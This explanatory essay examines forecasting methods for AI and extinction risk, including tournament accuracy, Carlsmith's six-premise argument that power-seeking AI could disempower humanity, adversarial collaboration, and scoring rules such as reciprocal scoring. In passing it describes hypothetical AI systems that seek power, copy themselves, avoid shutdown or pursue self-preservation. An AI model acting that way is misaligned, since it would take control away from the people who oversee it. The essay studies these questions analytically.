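The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. The AI specialists may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, in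 which case the AI specialists' greater accuracy was luck.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

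Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The pooled median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule and none of beating the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. These rules are not useful for forecasting AI extinction, because there is no trend to extend and predicting no change means giving extinction a probability of zero.

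The finding about AI has some support from another contest, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The two contests overlapped in time and both used the MATH benchmark, so they aren't fully independent tests, but together they make it harder to dismiss the superforecasters' errors as a quirk of one tournament.

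### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

The organisers had hoped that near-term accuracy would indicate whose long-term estimates to trust. They compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views about risk.

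The result can't show whether near-term forecasting skill carries over to long-term forecasts, because nobody yet knows whose long-term forecasts are accurate. But if skilled people are spread across the whole range of opinion, knowing who is skilled doesn't tell us which opinion to adopt.

Chance also had plenty of room to hide a real relationship. Thirty-eight questions aren't many, and many participants answered only some of them, so each person's score contains a lot of luck. Luck pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose that the correlation between true skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.3, and that skill accounts for 30% of the variance in people's scores. The correlation that we should expect to observe is then

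0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16.

With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so this one would fall short more than 40% of the time. Among the 30 AI experts alone, the threshold is about 0.36. The 30% is a guess, but a few dozen questions seem unlikely to produce a very reliable score.

Differences in skill among participants were also small. The only large gap in accuracy was between participants and the public, but the correlations compare participants with one another. A relationship between skill and opinion would have been easier to detect if the organisers had asked a thousand people of widely varying ability to do the whole tournament.

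The mixture of subjects is a further problem, because somebody who understood AI well could have lost that advantage by misjudging the price of hydrogen. Scores on the AI questions alone might be more closely related to views about AI risk. The group results suggest this, since the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to what AI achieved and to disaster. However, this compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways. An individual's score on four closely linked questions would also be even noisier than a score on 38 mixed ones.

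Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-range forecasts hardly differed. This is the most basic problem, and better statistics can't fix it, because if two people make the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't count in favour of either. Karger therefore predicted a muddled result months before the questions resolved.

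### What the 2030 questions could add

The next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the participants answered. The most useful one for AI may be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. It is unusual for a forecast to depend on one person's judgement, but it is clear whose answer resolves the question.

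Other questions concern American spending on computing research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These are closer than benchmark scores to the groups' real disagreement about what AI would do to the world. Some questions won't help in choosing between the groups because their forecasts were similar. For instance, both predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

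The 2030 results will also show whether the people who were accurate after two or three years are still accurate after eight. If they are, the organisers will have a better reason to revisit those people's views about 2100, and more resolved questions to identify them by.

### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The organisers also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Their median forecasts were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger's first thought was that the organisers had not needed to recruit either of those groups.

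The researchers then asked the same people the same questions again, this time with a list of eight or ten events of known probability to give them a feel for small numbers. The median for AI extinction fell from 2% (one in 50) to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from one in 20 to one in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

Anchoring is an obvious explanation, since people who see a list of tiny probabilities will tend to give a tiny probability. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest of those that remained. They may have been using the lowest example to mean "extremely unlikely", whatever its value. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the second version asked for odds ("1 in 1,000") where the first had asked for percentages, which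 could also be a cause. One reader suggested separating the two effects by showing some people very unlikely events in percentages and others fairly common events in odds.

The lower answers are not obviously more accurate. The specialists and superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Extinction from any cause can't be less likely than that, but the public's second answer was 600 times lower. Either both groups in the tournament greatly overestimated natural dangers such as asteroids, or the list of examples led the public to give answers that were much too low.

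Giving people a known risk for comparison can also help them estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The real figure is around one in 50,000. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way, but organisers can find out which ways of asking produce the best answers about known risks, then use those methods for unknown ones. The institute has begun a large experiment of this kind.

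A member of the institute's staff, replying to readers in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than it had affected the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. One reader agreed but pointed out that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the effect on the public would change the estimates by a factor of 600 or more. By 2024 the organisers had not tried the second version on either group. Both groups had answered the same version, so they would share any error its wording caused.

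### Who took part and how hard they argued

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. People who agree to spend months debating human extinction are probably also more open than most to the idea that it might happen.

Karger replies that the selection could have worked in the other direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to forecast them. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than most superforecasters. Karger also notes that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys, but those surveys may have attracted the same kinds of people,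 which makes the resemblance less reassuring.

Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, doubted that the experts knew much about AI. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly by asking each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions, even though a few mattered far more, such as when AGI would become dangerous. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

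Other participants complained about the format. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the details by the time they came. Another kept wanting to set up a call. The organisers' best answer is that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, so inactivity can't fully explain the lack of persuasion. That doesn't answer McCluskey's complaint, since a very active participant could still have spent most of the time on the wrong questions.

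The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT launched. Alexander reports that the institute called back a few participants in May 2023 and that most of them didn't want to change their forecasts. Over roughly the same period, users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. Because the institute called only a few participants and Metaculus users are a different group, it's hard to know how the full panel would have answered.

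Karger's other reply about engagement is about a later project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two sides of the debate over AI risk. One side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on that one subject. They came to understand each other's arguments, according to Karger, but their estimates hardly converged.

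## Panels that examined the reasons behind AI risk estimates

If one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.12%, those totals don't show where their reasoning differs. They might disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether it will be dangerous, or whether people could stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split his argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Two panels then gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

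### Six premises and two panels

Carlsmith was thinking of AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. His argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
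3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will escalate until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

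Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that every premise is true. Carlsmith's total was about 5%. He considered it unstable, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had revised.

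Twelve invited reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, wrote critiques of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and gave their own probabilities. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the results. The panel included at least ten superforecasters with AI expertise and at least eight without. They answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023.

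The reviewers' column below covers the nine who gave a number for every premise.

| | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median (range) | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% (25% to 90%) | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% (20% to 90%) | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 65% (0.1% to 80%) | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 63% (10% to 90%) | 25% |
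| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% (0.5% to 95%) | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% (50% to 98%) | 40% |
| Premises multiplied | 5% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Total as stated | 5% | 3.5% (0.00002% to 65%) | 1% |

The highest total among the twelve reviewers was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That is nearly four million times the lowest, from the philosopher David Thorstad.

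### Where the disagreement lies

The totals don't show that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for those premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5% and his estimates to 25%. They thought it quite likely that companies would want to build such systems and find it hard to make them safe, but very unlikely that the systems would then overpower humanity.

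Further evidence that AI is hard to make safe would do little to resolve the disagreement, because the superforecasters already accept that premise more readily than Carlsmith does. Evidence about whether governments and companies could contain a failure would help much more.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He was also reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he considers largely a matter of ethics. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of such arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A good forecasting record doesn't show that somebody is right about the moral ones. But the sixth premise isn't the main source of the gap, since replacing the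 superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Why organisers should multiply before they pool

Suppose one reviewer gives two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each reviewer's probabilities multiply to 0.09. If the organisers first average the probabilities for each premise, they get 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, nearly three times either reviewer's own figure.

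Two of Carlsmith's reviewers come close to this example. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance that they would cause $1 trillion of damage if the earlier premises held. An anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10%, respectively. Their other answers differed too, but both put the total risk at 2%. Multiplying their average answers on these two premises gives 26%, although each reviewer's own two answers multiply to less than 10%. If such systems turned out to be feasible and nothing else changed, Wallace's total would rise tenfold and the anonymous reviewer's by a ninth.

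The error can also go the other way. For two premises,

average of the totals = product of the averages + covariance.

The covariance is positive when reviewers who give a high probability to one premise tend to give a high probability to the other. If one reviewer gives 0.9 to both premises and another gives 0.1 to both, the products of their probabilities average 0.41, but multiplying the average probability for each premise gives 0.25.

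Medians don't follow this formula, but their product can also differ greatly from the median total. The product of the nine reviewers' medians is nearly three times their median total, while the superforecasters' product is only a fifth of theirs. Organisers can avoid the problem by having each person multiply their own probabilities and then pooling the totals. The medians for individual premises are still useful for finding where people disagree.

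### Looking for questions that would change minds

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which it studied what would persuade people who disagree about AI risk. The two sides ended at 20% and 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the collaboration worked.

Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were researchers worried about AI, many of whom Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested. The participants debated online for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and each had a fortnightly call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. Most of these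 questions would resolve by 2030.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the best into forecasting questions for ten-minute answers, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of the four most promising.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then work out what each person must believe if it didn't happen. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25%, gives an event a 20% chance, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened. They must then raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't, because

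0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

### How much the 2030 questions explained

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. They estimated that any single question could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

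The answers in 2030 could greatly change the gap between two people's risk estimates even if the expected change is small. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give a new safety method a 20% chance of passing some test by 2030. The sceptic's estimate will stay at 1% either way. If the method passes, the worried person's estimate falls to 5%, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 4. If it fails, the worried person's estimate must rise to 30%, and the gap grows to 29. The average gap is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 29 = 24 points, the same as before. Two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect its outcome to bring them closer on average.

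The organisers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising results at once. The 33 questions overlap, so their effects can't simply be added up, but together they could explain much more than any one question.

The two sides were mostly waiting for different evidence. The worried participants' best questions tended to be about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth and many measures of AI ability mattered less to both sides, though people often argue about them. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are responding to new evidence, but people who all wait for one another may be slow to change their views.

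### What explained the rest

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the public and political reaction to AI after the release of GPT-4 rather than their opponents' arguments. Similar stubbornness appears in other fields. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations clearly reported that somebody had changed their beliefs.

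Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply misunderstood each other. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, though some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them.

Timing seems to account for much of the disagreement. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the organisers asked about the chance of extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

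That question changed both the period and the range of outcomes, so either change could have narrowed the gap between the two groups. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%. The gap was still wide even though this question included disasters with many survivors, so the longer period probably did more to narrow it.

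Rosenberg and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on participants' accounts of their own reasoning, and people don't always know how they reached their views.

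### Whether panellists mean the same thing

Some apparent disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. Carlsmith warns that people who give different probabilities for a premise may be interpreting it differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's term for a system's understanding of power, could be defined in two ways. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that the systems Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith doubts that the differences between the two definitions are large enough to explain the gap.

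The adversarial collaboration had similar problems. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that really represented their interests. Someone who counts that case may give an early date without being worried about the outcome.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps arguments about AI risk in a computer model, planned to check how experts understood AI safety terms before asking them for probabilities. Each expert would sort cards with the terms on them into groups while explaining the choices aloud, and could put a term in several groups or add a missing one. The researchers would then compare the experts' responses to see who understood the terms differently. When they published the plan, they had tried the exercise only among themselves and had no easy way to summarise the results.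 They were also concerned that people who aren't worried about a particular danger might not know the technical term for it, so a question that used the term would get useful answers mainly from people who are worried.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and found that 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that we could always turn off, while people in the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives. Field gave everyone the same definition of AGI, but it described what the system could do and not whether it had goals, so two people could accept the definition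 and still picture very different systems.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. In the adversarial collaboration, several sceptics could explain instrumental convergence after weeks of study, but their group's median hardly changed.

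### Does splitting the argument bias the total?

Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, worried that a long list of premises would push the overall probability down. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten. People may also not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability.

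The list also presents catastrophe as something that requires many steps. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, prefers to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that requires four things to go right, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have, the chance of reaching that state is only 41%. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics likewise argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and a worried participant replied that survival would require many things to go right.

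Carlsmith tested his own estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, and again in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 5% each time. But he already knew his earlier answer and was trying to be consistent, so he admits the test does little to rule out bias. His better reply is that using fewer premises can hide necessary steps, which would bias the overall estimate upwards.

Kokotajlo's answers are some evidence for the objection. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Part of the difference could come from catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's six steps. The other eight reviewers who answered every premise gave an overall risk within a percentage point of the product of their probabilities, though they may have calculated it that way. A fairer test would give the premises to a random half of a panel and ask the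 other half only for the overall risk.

The bias could well be large for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but it can't explain why sceptics' estimates are so low. When the organisers asked for probabilities directly, the tournament's superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

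## Scoring one panel by its prediction of another

For its long-range questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the method the year before and tested it in two studies.

### How reciprocal scoring works

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and split them into two teams that don't communicate.
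2. The members of each team research the question and discuss it among themselves.
3. Each person submits an answer.
4. The organisers find each team's median and pay people more the closer they came to the other team's median.

You still answer a question about the world, but you are paid only for how well you predict the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work carefully and answer honestly, your best guess about its median is your best guess about the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for everybody to settle on.

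People could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could do no work and say zero, search the web briefly and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. Once all three have settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing alone. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer.

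That last assumption fails if a forecaster suspects the other team of bias or knows something it doesn't. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language can expect to score better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. And if an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model, the other team can't discover what that person knows by searching.

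Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize. If *α* is the weight a person puts on accuracy and *π* the weight on the prize, their best answer is

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × answer expected from the others) / (*α* + *π*).

When panelists expect others to give the same estimate as their own, their best answer is their honest one. But suppose a panelist's own estimate for AGI is 2060, they expect the others to say 2040, and the prize matters to them three times as much as accuracy. Their best answer is then 2045. A bigger prize encourages more research but also pulls answers further towards what people expect others to say.

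### Full marks for a shared mistake

Suppose the prize is $100 minus $1 times the square of the number of years between a person's answer and the other team's median, with a minimum of $0. Both teams have read the same influential report and have a median of 2040 for AGI. The report contains an error, and AGI arrives in 2050.

| Answer | Years from the other team's median | Prize | Years from the truth |
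|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0 | $100 | 10 |
| 2045 | 5 | $75 | 5 |
| 2050 | 10 | $0 | 0 |

A forecaster who spots an error that both panels share earns nothing by correcting it, and the prizes don't depend on when AGI arrives. The error cancels out, as it does when we compare the two panels' medians, but here the organisers are also paying people to keep it. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased and that their errors are independent. Harder work would help only if enough people on both panels found the error and expected the other panel to find it too.

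### An experiment with answers that could be checked

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. Each participant forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India.

The organisers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to come closest to the actual results, and another by trying to come closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery for the same prizes. The table gives each group's median. Error scores are relative to the lottery group's average, and lower scores are better.

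| | People | Error score | Minutes spent | Sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 | 1.35 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 | 2.0 |

Because people were randomly assigned to groups, this is good evidence that paying them to match superforecasters made them more accurate than paying them by lottery. It is weaker evidence that paying for matching works as well as paying for accuracy. When measured by mean scores instead of medians, the matching group's improvement over the lottery group was only two thirds as large as the accuracy group's, though chance could explain the difference.

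Participants gave five quantiles for each question. On a second measure, which used all five, the matching group did significantly worse than the accuracy group. But that measure adds up the squared distance of each quantile from the result, so it penalises forecasters for giving ranges as wide as their real uncertainty. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, a forecaster who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has a total error of 1,125. Narrowing the forecast to 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 would cut the error to 135. The matching group's typical ranges were wider than the accuracy group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so its worse score doesn't show that its ranges were worse.

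The main limitation is that participants weren't predicting each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such methods, points out that they were predicting a panel with a much better record. The organisers had also offered the superforecasters prizes for accuracy, and told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment therefore shows that people work about as hard to match a trusted panel as to match the facts. It doesn't show what two groups of AI experts would do if each were scored only on predicting the other.

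### Two teams that agreed about the pandemic

Karger and colleagues tried the two-team version in summer 2020, with about a dozen proven forecasters on each team. The teams estimated American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first assuming no sudden change of policy and then under 11 individual policies and two bundles of them. They had two weeks and worked alone for the first four days.

The teams ranked the 13 options similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A little of this agreement follows from logic. For instance, a bundle should save at least as many lives as any of its parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people at least as many as a ban on those of more than 50. But such rules determine the order of only 7 of the 78 possible pairs of options, so most of the agreement came from the forecasters' judgment.

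This result is still only evidence of repeatability, since both teams could read the same epidemiological models. Nobody can resolve the policy questions directly, but later research supports the forecast that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little. However, several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was considerably stricter than many of the rules and recommendations American authorities issued.

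The forecasts without a policy change resolved, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. At least half of the forecasters had put the chance of a total that high at 5% or less. New variants of the virus explain part of the error. Still, two teams of excellent forecasters had agreed closely on which policies would work, even though the group as a whole badly underestimated the number of deaths.

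Afterwards, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. Seven people, presumably the same ones, said they did this because their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three thought they had information the other team lacked. So over a third had sometimes responded to the prize in the way the theory warns about, though by their own estimate the effect was small.

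### The Bayesian truth serum

Any rule that rewards people for matching others puts those with unusual knowledge at a disadvantage. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx" if the other player probably won't know the species.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a rule that avoids this problem. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what percentage of people will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority chose it. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score as

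log (actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

Suppose 100 researchers say whether they expect AGI by 2040, and 40 say yes. Those who say yes predict that 50% of the panel will say yes, while those who say no predict that only 20% will. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 29%, so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.29), or about 0.33. The geometric mean for "no" is 66%, so "no" scores about −0.10, although 60 of the 100 chose it.

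Respondents can expect honest answers to score better because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A researcher who expects AGI by 2040 will think that view fairly common, and will expect the sceptics to underestimate how common it is. The researcher should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. A sceptic can reason the same way about "no".

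The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and correctly update them based on their own opinion. It also assumes a large sample in which everyone else is honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since people who share an opinion often make quite different predictions. In *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, Prelec (2019) also lists the assumption that respondents care only about their score. This is doubtful for AI risk, where a researcher may hope to influence regulation with a high or low answer.

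Even if every assumption holds, the method rewards sincere answers whether or not they are accurate. The 40 researchers who said yes get the higher score even if AGI does not arrive by 2040.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were made up. Participants who could win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items, even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. But Weaver and Prelec had told them that honest answers score higher, without explaining the formula, and Lehmann suspects that this assurance caused most of the effect. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave no such assurance and just showed people their scores. Participants claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on, which is some evidence that the scoring itself has an effect.

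### Questions that a panel settles by vote

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a roughly monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that some LEAP questions resolve based on outside data and others based on what the panelists themselves say later.

The AGI question from spring 2026 is one of the second kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

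The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree, and the median year of 2050 is conditional on agreement. Someone who held both views would give a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and their probability would not reach 50% until about 2057.

A vote has a great advantage over reciprocal scoring because the voters will have seen the AI systems they are judging. Someone has to judge whether a system meets this definition, since no public statistic measures it. A few hundred informed people are probably better judges than the one philosopher whose opinion decides a similar question in the tournament.

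A forecast of a panel's vote depends on how the panelists will behave as well as on what AI can do. The panel might recognise AGI ten years late, or its membership might change. Panelists would also be voting on questions they had forecast themselves, so someone who had predicted agreement by 2040 could have a small financial reason to vote yes. One vote will rarely change the result, but many panelists may be reluctant to admit they were wrong.

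### A 23% share reported as a 23% chance

An early LEAP question described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for reality. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose it, and 28% to choose the "slow" scenario.

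When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that the question had asked for a share of votes, and the institute corrected the text.

The two numbers can differ a lot. If *p* is a person's probability of rapid progress, the share of votes they should expect is

*p* × (share choosing "rapid" if it happens) + (1 − *p*) × (share choosing it anyway).

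Three experts with very different views could all answer 23%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 23% |

The original wording was right only for an expert like the one in the middle row, who trusts the panel completely. The 23% is still informative if we assume that the panel will judge fairly well. If at least 80% of panelists would recognise rapid progress when it occurred, and at most 5% would see it when it hadn't, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of rapid progress between 19% and 29%.

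This calculation also assumes that respondents answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. If Murphy and colleagues could confuse a share with a probability, some respondents probably did too, and correcting the report wouldn't change their answers.

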